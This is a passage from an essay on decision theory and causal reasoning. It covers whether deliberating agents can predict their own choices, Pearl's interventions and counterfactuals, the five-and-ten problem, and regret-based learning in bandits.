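Pereboom holds that an agent must not be certain what it will choose while it deliberates. Some philosophers go further and say that it must not even assign probabilities to its choices, because deliberating about a choice rules out predicting it. On their view, an agent deciding between red and white wine should not think that it is 70% likely to order the red.

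Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, uses bets to argue that an agent must treat its own choice as open while it deliberates. Suppose a robot prefers feeding a bunny to breaking a jar, and someone offers it a bet that pays 10 units if it feeds the bunny and nothing if it doesn't.

1. At a price of 9, the robot can feed the bunny and take the bet, which leaves it 1 unit better off than feeding the bunny without the bet.
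2. The same holds at any price below 10, so the most it should pay is the full 10. That is a betting rate of 1.
3. If betting rates measure degrees of belief, the robot is certain that it will feed the bunny.
4. An agent that is deliberating must regard each of its options as a serious possibility. Breaking the jar no longer is one, so feeding the bunny is the robot's only option.
5. The same reasoning applies to every choice. The advice to choose the best option then never rules anything out, because the agent has no inferior options.

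Levi avoids this result by refusing to give the robot probabilities for its own options. He says the argument depends on step 3. He agrees with Wolfgang Spohn, who defended the thesis in 1977, that such probabilities are useless for deciding, but he doesn't claim that they are incoherent.

Step 3 is the weak point. The robot pays 9 units for the bet because it can make sure it wins, so the price reflects its control over the outcome rather than its evidence about it. Wlodek Rabinowicz objected that an agent that doubts it would follow through might be wary of the bet. Levi replied that such an agent doesn't have "feed the bunny and take the bet" as an option at all. His reply is fair, but it suggests that a bet on one's own choice is a poor way to measure belief.

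In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek argues that forbidding agents to assign probabilities to their own choices while they deliberate has absurd consequences. A diner choosing a wine can surely think she is more likely to order red wine than red wine followed by port, and least likely to order the shot of petrol that is also on the menu. Someone choosing between two jobs becomes more likely to take one when the dean adds $10,000 to its salary, even if she hasn't finished deciding. The ban would also cover events that depend on the choice. If a man is deciding between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq, he couldn't assign a probability to her worrying. And if you had worked out how likely an agent was to choose each option, and then discovered that you were the agent, it would be strange to have to give up those probabilities.

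*Deliberation and Prediction* (2016) replies that Hájek overlooks the most plausible version of the view. In *Heart of DARCness*, Liu and Price (2019) try to identify what is right in it. They first argue that gaps in belief are ordinary. A detective who was 75% confident that the butler did it, and who then found new evidence, has no settled degree of confidence in his guilt while she thinks it over, nor in whether he will strike again. If deliberation is a kind of updating, we should expect similar gaps when an agent deliberates.

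That defense depends on how the agent works. Liu and Price imagine a robot that makes random choices by unplugging its own processor and tossing it like a coin. It can't estimate its chances during the toss, because the processor it would use to estimate them is in the air. A second robot has a separate internal coin and can keep estimating its chances at 50% while the coin spins. People may be more like the first robot, if choosing takes up all their attention. A computer can easily be like the second, because one process can estimate what another is about to select.

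Their other defense is meant to hold however the agent works. When someone asks whether you believe that it will rain, you normally answer by thinking about the weather, not by studying yourself. Likewise, you answer "What are you going to do?" by considering what to do. If a guesthouse owner asks whether you will have toast, and then whether you expect to order toast today, the second question just repeats the first. A phone could predict your order from your habits, but it isn't responsible for your choice, so Liu and Price don't count it as part of the agent.

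In *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, Liu and Price (2019) conclude that the remaining dispute is largely verbal and that the decision theorist James Joyce agrees in substance with the defenders of Levi's thesis. Joyce rejects the thesis and treats a half-formed intention as a degree of belief about what one will do. In *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, Joyce (2007) says that deliberating agents are free to believe what they want about their own actions, because these beliefs are so closely tied to the causes of the actions. But he also says that it is always a fallacy to reason "I am likely to do this, so I should".

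They agree that an agent's forecast of what it will do is not a reason to do it, and a programmer needs to take this into account. Suppose an engineer gave each of Willy's actions a bonus in proportion to how likely Willy was to take it. If the jar had a small early lead, it would get a larger bonus, and Willy would become even more likely to choose it, although nothing about the jar had improved. Willy can safely store a forecast of its own behavior as long as the forecast doesn't count as a reason.

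### Evidence about motives

In his 2008 slides *Simpson's Paradox, Actions, Decisions, and Free Will*, Pearl reaches a similar rule from causal reasoning. He distinguishes a compelled act, which we explain as a reaction to its causes, from a free act, which the agent regards as a decision. According to a short verse in the slides, the evidence an act gives about its motives "should never be used to help one decide" whether to choose that act.

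His figures for 80 patients show why:

| | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 18 of 30 (60%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Women | 2 of 10 (20%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| Everyone | 20 of 40 (50%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |

The drug seems to help patients as a whole, yet it seems to harm both men and women. Men recover more often with or without it, and three quarters of those who took it were men. This reversal is known as Simpson's paradox.

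To connect the figures with motives, suppose the rows stand not for men and women but for a strong and a weak constitution, which patients can't observe in themselves. A strong constitution makes people more inclined to take the drug and also more likely to recover. The arrows in this small diagram run from causes to effects:

- **The act as an effect of motives:** constitution → drug, constitution → recovery, drug → recovery.
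- **The act as free:** constitution → recovery, drug → recovery.

An intervention sets a variable from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. In the diagram, it removes every arrow into the drug and leaves the others alone. Half of the patients have a strong constitution, and once the first arrow is gone, that proportion is the same with or without the drug. The chance of recovery is then 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4 with the drug and 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.5 without it. So a patient should refuse the drug, even though the people who took it did better.

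She may still learn something from her own inclinations. If she notices that she is drawn to the drug, she might raise the chance that she has a strong constitution from 50% to 75%. But she has to use 75% for both options, which gives 50% with the drug and 60% without it. She would be wrong to assume a strong constitution when she imagines taking the drug and a weak one when she imagines refusing it.

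Only the arrows that point into the act are removed. Pearl also considers the same numbers with rows that represent blood pressure, which the drug changes. In that model no arrows point into the drug, so none are removed, and the patient should take the drug because the overall figures of 50% and 40% are the right guide. The statistics are identical in the two cases but the right decisions are opposite, so choosing correctly requires knowledge of the causes, however much data there is about who took the drug and who recovered.

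When an agent deliberates, it cuts its act off from the act's causes only in its own model. Ismael emphasizes that no variable is ever actually cut off from its past, and that the fundamental laws don't specify what would happen if one were. A robot can therefore keep the arrow from an act's causes to the act when it predicts what another robot will do, and delete that arrow when it decides what to do itself, without contradicting itself.

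Pearl nonetheless calls free will an illusion, of a kind that needs a computational explanation. He asks four questions about it:

1. What mental activity produces the illusion of acting freely?
2. Why and how does that activity produce it?
3. How do we survive the distortion, and is it harmless, or dispensable?
4. What is the illusion useful for, computationally?

The drug example suggests an answer to the fourth. An agent that treats its act as free can work out what each option would cause without first explaining why it would choose that option. As for the third, "illusion" may be too strong a word. The diagram with the arrow removed is a correct tool for comparing options, and it misleads the agent only if the agent concludes from the missing arrow that its choices have no causes.

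### "Could" as a label

Yudkowsky (2008), an AI theorist, asks in the post *Possibility and Could-ness* what a simple planning program has to keep track of. One such program starts from the present situation and lists every situation it can find a way to reach. If it can drive from San Jose to San Francisco, and from San Francisco to Berkeley, it labels both San Francisco and Berkeley as reachable. It doesn't drive anywhere until it finds a route to its goal.

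The planning program first labels its own basic actions as reachable, then extends the label to whatever those actions would bring about. If you can throw a rock, and a thrown rock would break the window, then you can break the window. Yudkowsky suggests that the human brain runs a similar planner, and that "I could" is what it feels like to have a situation labeled as reachable. People then mistake the label for a feature of the world. When they hear that physics allows only one future, they take this to mean that every action but one should be labeled "impossible", which conflicts with the labels their planner has already assigned.

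The planner needs the labels because, like greedy John, it has to work out where each action would lead before it can select one. On this account, a man with no wish to die can truthfully say that he could jump off a cliff, even if it is physically impossible that he will. Jumping is one of his basic actions, though his planner will never select it.

In the companion essay *The Ultimate Source*, Yudkowsky says that the feeling of freedom comes from having several actions labeled reachable while not yet knowing which one you will take. This is close to Kapitan's pair of presumptions, which Kapitan reached by asking what a hiker would say, whereas Yudkowsky asked what a search program has to store.

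Yudkowsky goes on to say that possibility, like probability, is in the mind. The label "reachable" is in the planner's mind, but its purpose seems to be to describe what the planner can actually do, and it can be false. If the bridge is down, a planner that labels Berkeley reachable is wrong. Willy would be wrong in the same way if it listed the jar as reachable when somebody had bolted down its arm.

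### How to take the wrong bill

A planner also needs to be right about what would follow from the actions it rejects. This is harder than it looks if the planner knows its own program. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent that cares only about money can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It should obviously take the $10 bill.

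If the agent is already certain that it will take the five, it can't compute the expected value of taking the ten in the usual way. That calculation uses the probability of each payoff given that the agent takes the ten, which is the probability that it takes the ten and gets that payoff, divided by the probability that it takes the ten. Both probabilities are zero, so the result is undefined.

An agent that uses proofs instead of probabilities can fail in a stranger way. Its program searches for proofs of statements of the form "if the agent takes the five, the payoff is x, and if the agent takes the ten, the payoff is y", where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10. The agent takes the five if it finds a proof of such a statement with x greater than y, and otherwise it takes the ten. A second program, the universe, pays out the value of whichever bill the agent takes. The agent has the code of both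 programs.

Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the five, the payoff is 5, and if the agent takes the ten, the payoff is 0". The second half looks plainly false. But consider what happens if P has a proof:

1. The agent's search finds a proof with x greater than y, so the agent takes the five.
2. The universe pays 5, which makes the first half of P true.
3. The agent doesn't take the ten. In ordinary logic, "if X, then Y" counts as true whenever X is false, so the second half of P is true as well.
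4. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true.

The agent can work through these steps itself, but they prove only that if P is provable, then P is true. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this can also prove P. In symbols, this is □(□P → P) → □P, where □ means "it is provable that". If the search runs for long enough, the agent therefore finds a proof of P and takes the five.

A system usually can't prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, so the theorem doesn't justify believing just any statement. When the system can prove this about a statement P, the argument starts by constructing a sentence L that amounts to "if L is provable, then P is true".

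1. Suppose L is provable. Then the system can prove "if L is provable, then P is true", because that is what L amounts to.
2. It can also prove that L is provable, because checking a proof is mechanical. Putting these together, it can prove P.
3. So if L is provable, P is provable, and the system can establish this for itself.
4. We assumed that it can also prove that P is true if provable. It can therefore prove "if L is provable, then P is true". But that is L, so it has now proved L.
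5. Since it has proved L, it can prove that L is provable, and from that and L it can prove P.

The standard logics of knowledge and belief rest on similar assumptions. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several of these logics, which underlie most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy, become inconsistent once agents can reason about themselves. It offers two replacements that avoid this inconsistency. Even with a consistent logic of belief, the agent would still need a way to determine what would happen if it took the ten.

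The agent's proof, which Demski and Garrabrant call spurious, contains no logical mistake. Once the agent takes the five, "if the agent takes the ten, the payoff is 0" is true, and so is "if the agent takes the ten, the payoff is a million". The designer's mistake was to use the logical "if" in place of "what would happen if". The agent can't correct this error by thinking longer, because longer searches lead it to the proof.

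Meeting Kapitan's and Pereboom's conditions for deliberation doesn't protect a formal agent from misjudging its options. The agent may begin its search without knowing which bill it will take, and it would take the ten if its program selected it. Both options are therefore open in Kapitan's sense and in Pereboom's, but the agent still believes, absurdly, that taking the ten would be terrible. Humans can have absurd thoughts about untaken options too. Asked what would have to be true for you to take the five, you might say "I'd have to be blind". This does no harm because you take the ten anyway, but the formal agent's absurd belief is about the better option and can lead it to take the five.

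### Repairs and their limits

One repair is to have the agent look for any proof about the payoffs, starting with the shortest. It will quickly find that the five pays 5 and the ten pays 10, and take the ten. But this works only because the universe program is so simple. If the program paid the same amounts after a long calculation, the proof of the actual payoffs would get longer while the spurious proof would hardly grow, and the agent might find the spurious one first.

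Being uncertain of what it will do doesn't make an agent's expectations sensible. People often suggest that real agents always have some of this uncertainty, since hardware can fail, and that does avoid dividing by zero. But suppose a robot almost always turns left, and would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It may conclude that turning right would be a disaster, because a robot that turns right has damaged circuits. If this is why it keeps turning left, it has made the mistake Pearl warns against in his verse, by treating the probable cause of an act as one of its consequences.

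A third repair, epsilon-exploration, makes the agent take each action a small fraction of the time so that it finds out what happens. The agent mustn't be able to tell when it is about to explore, or it could treat exploration as a special case and learn nothing about its normal choices. To prevent this, Demski and Garrabrant suggest that the agent do something else whenever it becomes too sure of what it will do. An agent that repeatedly faces the two bills will eventually take the ten and see that it pays 10.

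But a random act can have different results from the same act done as a policy. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that explores through random acts applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its source code. A rare, random theft might go unpunished, because the interviewer couldn't have foreseen it or regards it as a fluke. The agent would then learn from exploration that stealing is worthwhile. But if it made stealing its policy, the interviewer would see this in the code and not hire it.

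We could also cut the output line, as McCarthy and Hayes do with their automata. If we put a 10 into the universe program where the agent's choice should go, it pays 10, and if we put in a 5, it pays 5. This is Pearl's intervention again. It solves the problem as stated because the agent's choice enters the universe program at a clearly marked place. Demski and Garrabrant point out that whoever sets up the problem this way has already divided the world into an agent and everything else, "which is most of the work".

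The division is less obvious when the world contains something that behaves like the agent. If two robots run the same code and have had the same experiences, it is unclear whether one should reason as if it were choosing for both. Cutting one robot's output line changes only that robot's act, although in fact the two robots' acts will match. The interviewer raises a similar difficulty, since her decision depends on the program that produces the act, and a cut at the output comes too late to affect her. In such cases, Pearl's rule about motives is reliable only if the diagram is accurate. If the guard's policy causes both the theft and the refusal to hire, a guard choosing a policy has to include both effects.

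In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein examine two ways of reasoning about what would happen if a deterministic program did something it will not do. One uses causal diagrams like Pearl's, and the other uses proof search. Demski and Garrabrant later listed the problem as still open.

Prediction gets more complicated if the agent hears the forecast, because the forecast can affect what it does. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers the claim that if an agent is free to choose, her actions can't always be predicted, even with full information about her and her situation and no randomness in how she decides. Nobody can correctly tell a robot what it will do next if it does the opposite of any forecast it hears. This seems to support the claim, but an engineer who keeps quiet can still work out from the robot's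 code what it will do, so the robot limits only what a predictor can announce. If a robot would instead act as predicted on either of two forecasts, whoever delivers the forecast can decide what it does.

### Acting without comparing

An agent that doesn't deliberate avoids this problem. A thermostat turns on the heating when the temperature falls below a set point, and a simple robot vacuum cleaner turns when its bumper touches a wall. Neither represents the action it doesn't take. A robot with the single rule "take the bill with the larger number" would take the ten every time and never prove anything about the five.

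So an agent can select an action without representing the ones it rejects, though we might reserve the word "choose" for selection by comparison. But like the tic-tac-toe table, the rule can't adjust when circumstances change. If someone announces that the ten is counterfeit, the robot will still take it, while a planner that hears this will take the five. To do this, the planner has to consider both bills, but only before it acts. After taking the five, it can safely erase everything it computed about the ten, unless it will have to choose between bills again.

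## How can an agent work out what would have happened had it acted differently?

A planner that will face the same kind of choice again has a reason to review the last one, but it observes only the result of what it did. To work out what another act would have led to on that occasion, it needs a model of how its acts and circumstances together produce results.

Pearl's structural causal model contains observable variables and unobserved background factors. Each observable variable has one equation, which describes how other variables and background factors produce its value. The model also assigns probabilities to the possible values of the background factors. Once these values are fixed, the equations determine everything else, so all the uncertainty is about the background factors.

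### Seeing, doing and imagining

We can use such a model to ask three kinds of question. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, link them to seeing, doing and imagining, and illustrate them with an invented disease to which a quarter of the patients are naturally resistant. With a certain drug, every resistant patient survives and every other patient dies. Without it, 70% of the resistant patients and 30% of the others survive. Doctors can't observe resistance, but they prescribe the drug mostly to patients with high blood pressure, which only resistant patients have.

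- **Association:** what should we expect after observing something? Of the patients who take the drug, 74% survive, against 32% of those who don't.
- **Intervention:** what would happen if we set a variable from outside? If everyone had to take the drug, 25% would survive, against 40% if nobody took it.
- **Counterfactual:** given what did happen, what would have happened under a different act? Of the patients who went without the drug and died, about 2% would have lived had they taken it.

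A doctor who wonders whether she should have treated the patients who died is asking the third question, and she has little reason to blame herself. About 89% of the untreated patients who survived would have died if she had given them the drug.

### Three steps

Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, answers such questions in three steps, which he calls abduction, action and prediction. Suppose that Willy, the robot from Tomasik's essay, can either hold out a carrot or set it down and back away. The bunny is hungry, wary or full, and Willy can't tell which:

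| Bunny's mood | Chance beforehand | Willy holds out the carrot | Willy sets it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | 50% | eats | eats |
| Wary | 30% | doesn't eat | eats |
| Full | 20% | doesn't eat | doesn't eat |

Willy is programmed to hold out the carrot whenever its battery is more than half charged. Today the battery is at 70%, so Willy holds out the carrot, and the bunny doesn't eat. Would the bunny have eaten if Willy had set the carrot down?

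1. **Abduction:** infer the hidden circumstances from what happened. A hungry bunny would have eaten, so this one was wary or full. The chance that it was wary is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 60%, which leaves 40% for full.
2. **Action:** replace the rule that selected the act with "set the carrot down", and leave everything else alone. The battery stays at 70%, and the chances of each mood stay as they were after the first step.
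3. **Prediction:** work out the result in the altered model. A wary bunny eats and a full one doesn't, so the answer is 60%.

Before the attempt, setting the carrot down had an 80% chance of success. The drop to 60% comes entirely from the first step, because the failure is evidence about this bunny's mood that day.

The second step differs from learning a new fact. Pearl explains this with two sentences about Kennedy's assassination. Most people accept "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did", because they take it as given that Kennedy died. Few accept "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have", because they go back to before the shot and imagine what would have happened without it. Similarly, someone who learned that Willy had in fact set the carrot down would conclude that Willy's battery was low, but someone who only supposes this to work out the counterfactual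 should conclude nothing about the battery.

Taylor and Dennett left it vague how similar the alternatives have to be to the actual case. Pearl's procedure makes this definite by changing only the equation for the act. He tests it on the sentence "Had Nixon pressed the button, a nuclear war would have started". The philosopher Kit Fine had objected that a world in which Nixon presses the button and someone has disconnected the switch is far more like ours than a world after a nuclear war. On Pearl's account the switch stays connected, because nobody has to disconnect it for Nixon to press the button. Two people with different equations will still get different answers, but they will be able to see which equations they disagree about.

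The second step doesn't guarantee that the agent could have performed the other act. If someone had bolted down Willy's arm, we could still write "set the carrot down" into the model and compute a result. Chakraborty, Pym and Caulfield, in *A Resource-Aware Structural Causal Semantics for Feasibility Analysis of Counterfactuals*, raise this problem for organizations, where permissions, procedures and authority limit what anyone can do. So the list of acts the agent could have performed has to come from outside the three steps, for example from McCarthy and Hayes's test of cutting the output lines.

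### Two models that no experiment can tell apart

Suppose a robot can press button 0 or button 1. X is the button it presses, and Y is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. A fair coin U, which nobody sees, comes up 0 or 1. In model A, Y = U, so the button makes no difference. In model B, Y = X ⊕ U, where ⊕ is "exclusive or", so Y is 1 when exactly one of X and U is 1.

| Coin | Model A, button 0 | Model A, button 1 | Model B, button 0 | Model B, button 1 |
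|---|---|---|---|---|
| U = 0 | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| U = 1 | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds | fails |

In both models, each button succeeds half the time, so an engineer couldn't tell which model was right even after a million randomized trials.

The robot presses button 1 and fails. If model A is correct, the coin came up 0, and button 0 would have failed too. If model B is correct, the coin came up 1, and button 0 would have succeeded. "I should have pressed the other button" is therefore false in model A and true in model B. But if the coin is tossed again each round, both buttons have a 50% chance of success on the next round in either model. The robot should therefore follow the same policy whichever model it believes.

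Patrik Hoyer, of the University of Helsinki, raised a similar doubt in *The meaning of counterfactuals* (2006), telling Pearl that counterfactuals seemed to him to be "answering the wrong question". He is right about a robot whose only goal is to do well on fresh coins, but counterfactuals matter for assigning blame. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues use almost the same pair of models for a patient who took a treatment and died. In one model the patient would have died anyway, and in the other the treatment killed him. His family would want to know which is true, even if the answer changed no future prescription.

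### The causal hierarchy theorem

The two models are deliberately simple, but the problem is general. Bareinboim and colleagues prove what they call the causal hierarchy theorem, which says that for almost any structural causal model, there is another that gives the same result for every possible experiment but a different answer to some counterfactual question. "Almost any" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. The theorem also shows that, for almost any model, observational data don't determine the results of every experiment.

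Willy's bunny shows why exceptions are so rare. We add a fourth mood, tame, in which the bunny eats only from the hand. Then we take one percentage point each from hungry and full, and give one each to wary and tame. The chances are now 49% hungry, 31% wary, 19% full and 1% tame. A carrot in the hand still works 49 + 1 = 50% of the time and a carrot on the floor 49 + 31 = 80%, so no experiment could detect the change. But when a carrot in the hand has failed, the chance that one on the floor would have worked is now 31 / (31 + 19) = 62%, up from 60%. The theorem's proof relies on similar small swaps.

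We can keep swapping until the chance of a full bunny is zero. That leaves 30% hungry, 50% wary and 20% tame, and raises the answer to 100%. An engineer who knows only the two success rates, 50% and 80%, can therefore conclude only that the answer is between 60% and 100%. *Counterfactual Probabilities* (Balke and Pearl, 1994) gives a general procedure for finding such bounds. Knowing the mechanism can narrow them. If we know that any bunny willing to eat from the hand is also willing to eat from the floor, there are no tame bunnies and the answer is exactly 60%.

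*Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) treats the counterfactual part of a model as a choice, "arbitrary and unfalsifiable", which an analyst can make separately from the part that experiments can test. This is sensible for models A and B only as long as nobody can open the machine and examine the coin. Bareinboim and colleagues point out that in fields such as Newtonian physics, people sometimes know the mechanisms and can compute the counterfactuals from them. A chess program has this kind of knowledge about the rules of chess, but seldom about its opponent.

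### Which counterfactuals can an experiment reach?

In *Counterfactual Realizability*, Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025) work out which counterfactuals can be studied by experiment. Researchers had commonly assumed that none could. The paper assumes that a unit, such as a patient or a round of play, can go through any given mechanism only once. A doctor can't give a patient a drug, observe the result, and then try the same patient without the drug. An antidote doesn't help, because the patient may have developed a tolerance and is in effect a new patient.

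But researchers can sometimes record what someone was about to do and then randomize what they actually do. With enough people, this shows how those who were about to choose one option fare with the other. An ordinary randomized trial loses this information because random assignment replaces each person's choice and nobody records what it would have been.

Randomizing a mechanism's input can also help. In one of Raghavan and Bareinboim's examples, auditors suspect that an automated speeding-ticket system penalizes certain car colors. Color might affect tickets directly or by influencing how fast people drive. The auditors take real footage and recolor the car, so the system judges driving that happened under the original color while seeing a different one.

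One general test of whether quantities can be measured together is to trace back everything that contributes to them. An experimenter with enough control can collect the sample unless some variable would need to have its value under two different settings at once, in which case nobody can. "The bunny refused the carrot from the hand and would have taken it from the floor" fails the test because it involves one bunny's response under two settings. "Willy was about to hold out the carrot, and the bunny takes it from the floor" passes. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) emphasizes that a counterfactual that fails the test can still have a definite meaning.

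When an agent that acts in the physical world has tried one act and failed, the question of whether the other act would have worked fails the test. If the agent instead asks, before acting, whether the other act would work better than the one it is about to take, that question can pass.

Some artificial agents can have this question answered more easily than people can, because the assumption that a unit goes through a mechanism only once, which holds for patients and bunnies, need not hold for them. If an engineer has saved the complete state of a simulated world, including the coin, she can restore it and have the robot press the other button. One such replay would be enough to tell model A from model B.

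### When does looking back help?

Learning what the other button would have done helps the robot a great deal if someone tossed the coin once, at the factory, but not at all if the coin is tossed again each time. With a single toss, a failure with button 1 means that button 0 will always work in model B, but that neither button will ever work in model A.

The same goes for the bunny. If its mood lasts all afternoon, setting the carrot down after the bunny has refused it from Willy's hand has a 60% chance of success instead of the usual 80%. Suppose Willy has another job worth 0.7 times as much as feeding the bunny. Willy should set the carrot down for a bunny it knows nothing about, since 0.8 is more than 0.7, but do the other job if the bunny has just refused a carrot from Willy's hand, since 0.6 is less than 0.7.

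Looking back can also help if the coin changes but the robot can tell how it has landed. Suppose a lamp lights up whenever the coin shows 1. If model B is correct, the robot can review its failures and find that whenever button 1 failed, the lamp was on and button 0 would have worked. It can then succeed every time by pressing 0 when the lamp is on and 1 when it is off. In model A, the robot can use the lamp to predict the result but not to change it.

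In both cases, however, the counterfactual becomes useful when it becomes testable. Once the coin lasts or the lamp is there, the robot can find out which model is right by trying both buttons in the same circumstances. It could learn "when the lamp is on, press 0" from those trials without thinking about what it should have done. Reviewing old failures can save it some trials, provided it already has good reason to believe model B.

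### The casino

An agent's own inclination can do the work of the lamp. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015), in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, imagine a casino with two slot machines. It has discovered that two things together predict which machine a gambler will pick: whether she is drunk and whether the machines are blinking. Gamblers don't know this about themselves. The casino programs its machines to exploit it, and all four combinations are equally common:

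| Gambler | Machines | Machine she is drawn to | Chance of winning there | Chance of winning on the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | not blinking | 1 | 10% | 50% |
| Sober | blinking | 2 | 10% | 50% |
| Drunk | not blinking | 2 | 20% | 40% |
| Drunk | blinking | 1 | 20% | 40% |

A gambler who follows her inclination wins (10 + 10 + 20 + 20) / 4 = 15% of the time. One who tosses a coin wins 30% of the time, the average of the last two columns, and so does one who always plays machine 1 or always plays machine 2. The law requires machines to pay out at least 30% of the time, and inspectors who assign players to machines at random find that these machines comply.

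A gambler who notices which machine she is drawn to and plays the other one wins (50 + 50 + 40 + 40) / 4 = 45% of the time. She doesn't need to know about the drinking or the blinking, and knowing about both wouldn't help her win more often, because the other machine pays more in every row.

Under Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl's regret decision criterion, an agent picks the act a with the highest E(Yₐ | X = x), where Yₐ is the payoff it would get from a and x is the act it was inclined toward. To estimate these values, the agent stops just before acting, notes its inclination, and then tries out the options.

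The gambler can take her inclination into account without breaking Pearl's rule that an agent shouldn't choose an act based on the evidence the act would give about its motives. Her inclination comes before the act, and she uses it to evaluate both machines, just as the patient who felt drawn to the drug used the same 75% for both of her options. The gambler would break the rule only if she assumed a different inclination for each machine she considered.

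They tested the idea in simulations of 1,000 plays each, using Thompson sampling, a standard learning algorithm that tries each option about as often as it seems likely to be the best. They measured regret, the number of wins lost compared with always playing the better machine for the hidden conditions. When the algorithm couldn't observe the gambler's inclination, it lost about 150 wins per 1,000 plays, as many as a coin toss would. When it could, it lost 11. Their own method, which also starts from records of how gamblers do when they follow their inclinations, lost about 1.

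So almost all of the improvement came from letting the algorithm see the inclination, which it could use like any other clue. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl caution that not every variable is safe to use this way, and that it takes causal knowledge to tell which ones are. The result still supports retrospective judgment less than the name of the rule suggests, because the gambler consults her inclination before she plays and asks which machine would be better now.

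Raghavan and Bareinboim extend the idea with the example of a woman who wants to limit her time on a social media platform that exploits her habits. Each evening she uses it on her computer or her phone. If she follows her inclination, she stays within her limit 65% of the time. Choosing the device at random raises this to 70%, and taking her inclination into account raises it to 75%. She reaches 80% if she also logs in on a randomly chosen device to see which ad appears before deciding which device to use. The counterfactual analysis matters more here, since an algorithm that treated her inclination and the ad as ordinary clues had much higher regret.

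A robot could have inclinations in the relevant sense. Suppose a fast, trained policy proposes an act and a slower planner decides whether to accept it. The proposal is informative if the policy responds to something the planner can't observe, such as details of a camera image. If the planner has all the same inputs and knows how the policy uses them, the proposal adds no information.

### Experiences one did not quite have

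Costello and McCarthy (1999) argue in *Useful Counterfactuals* that counterfactuals let a reasoner "learn from experiences that they did not quite have". Their example is a driver who overtakes near the top of a hill. Nothing happens, but a passenger remarks that if another car had come over the hill just then, there would have been a head-on collision. If the driver believes this, he will be more careful about overtaking.

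McCarthy's basic idea goes back to *Explaining Counterfactuals with Cartesian Products* (1977). If x = 1, y = 2 and z = 3, then for a function f(x, y, z), "if y were 5, f would be 7" is true exactly when f(1, 5, 3) = 7. We change one coordinate and keep the others fixed. The answer depends on the choice of coordinates. Suppose Willy is 1 meter from the wall and the bunny is 3 meters from it. If Willy had been at 2 meters, the bunny would still have been at 3 meters when the coordinates are the two positions, but at 4 meters when they are Willy's position and the gap between the two.

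In an open review of *Useful Counterfactuals*, Pearl argued that all true counterfactuals are useful because they express the same knowledge as scientific laws. For example, one can state Ohm's law by saying what the voltage would have been had the current been different. He objected that the uses Costello and McCarthy list, including learning and prediction, are therefore not special to counterfactuals, and that ordinary "domain knowledge" would serve equally well. He also asked how to choose the coordinates. His own answer is to hold the mechanisms fixed, and he challenged Costello and McCarthy to evaluate a counterfactual about a firing squad without his three steps. A captain orders two riflemen to shoot, and the prisoner dies. Would the prisoner have died if the first rifleman had not fired? We infer the order from the death, then suppose that the first rifleman did not fire despite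 the order, and conclude that the second rifleman's shot would still have killed the prisoner.

Costello and McCarthy replied that the firing squad illustrates their point, because believing that sentence wouldn't help anyone design a better firing squad or escape from one, and it follows entirely from theory rather than from any particular experience. They count a counterfactual as useful if believing it can change what someone does. The one about the car is useful because it implies that passing in those conditions is unsafe, which is not itself a counterfactual. They agreed with Pearl that their theorem connecting the two approaches does not explain where the coordinates or mechanisms come from.

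Pearl seems to be right that the driver could store the lesson as an ordinary rule. McCarthy had granted in *The AI uses of counterfactuals* (1985) that ordinary conditionals could certainly replace some uses of counterfactuals. Suppose the driver could see only 150 meters ahead, and the pass took 8 seconds at 25 meters per second. He covered 200 meters in the wrong lane, and an oncoming car at the same speed would have covered another 200. The rule "Passing at this speed takes 400 meters of clear road" is all he needs for next time.

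Costello and McCarthy are right about how the driver might learn the rule. He had no accident, so if he learned only from results, he would count the pass as a success. To see how close he came to an accident, he has to combine the facts of this one trip with what he knows about cars. Whether people actually learn this way is less certain. In an experiment reported in *Learning to Plan from Actual and Counterfactual Experiences* (Yang and Gerstenberg, 2025), people who simulated alternatives to what they had seen did not learn a better model of the world.

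The passenger's remark also differs from the thought "I should have stayed behind" because it changes the traffic, not the driver's act. If the driver applies Pearl's three steps to his own act, he infers from the uneventful trip that the other lane was empty, supposes that he stayed behind the slow car, and concludes that he would have arrived later. By that comparison, passing was the better choice. To learn that passing was a bad choice, he has to consider the cars that might have been coming, given what he could see when he pulled out.

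## Can an agent learn without asking what it should have done?

Some learning programs calculate after every move how much better each of the other moves would have done, while others improve without calculating the result of any alternative. If an agent had to compare its move with the alternatives afterward in order to learn, the programs that don't do this should fail at tasks the others can learn, or at least do worse.

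### Regret in rock-paper-scissors

In learning theory, regret is the reward an agent would have gained by acting differently minus the reward it got. The commonest version, external regret, compares what the agent did over T rounds with the best single action it could have repeated throughout:

R(T) = maxₐ Σₜ [u(a, bₜ) − u(aₜ, bₜ)]

Here aₜ is the agent's action in round t, bₜ is what its opponent or environment did in that round, and u is the payoff. If R(T)/T shrinks toward zero, the agent ends up doing about as well per round as if it had known the best fixed action from the start. (Internal regret, a finer measure, matters more for coordination.)

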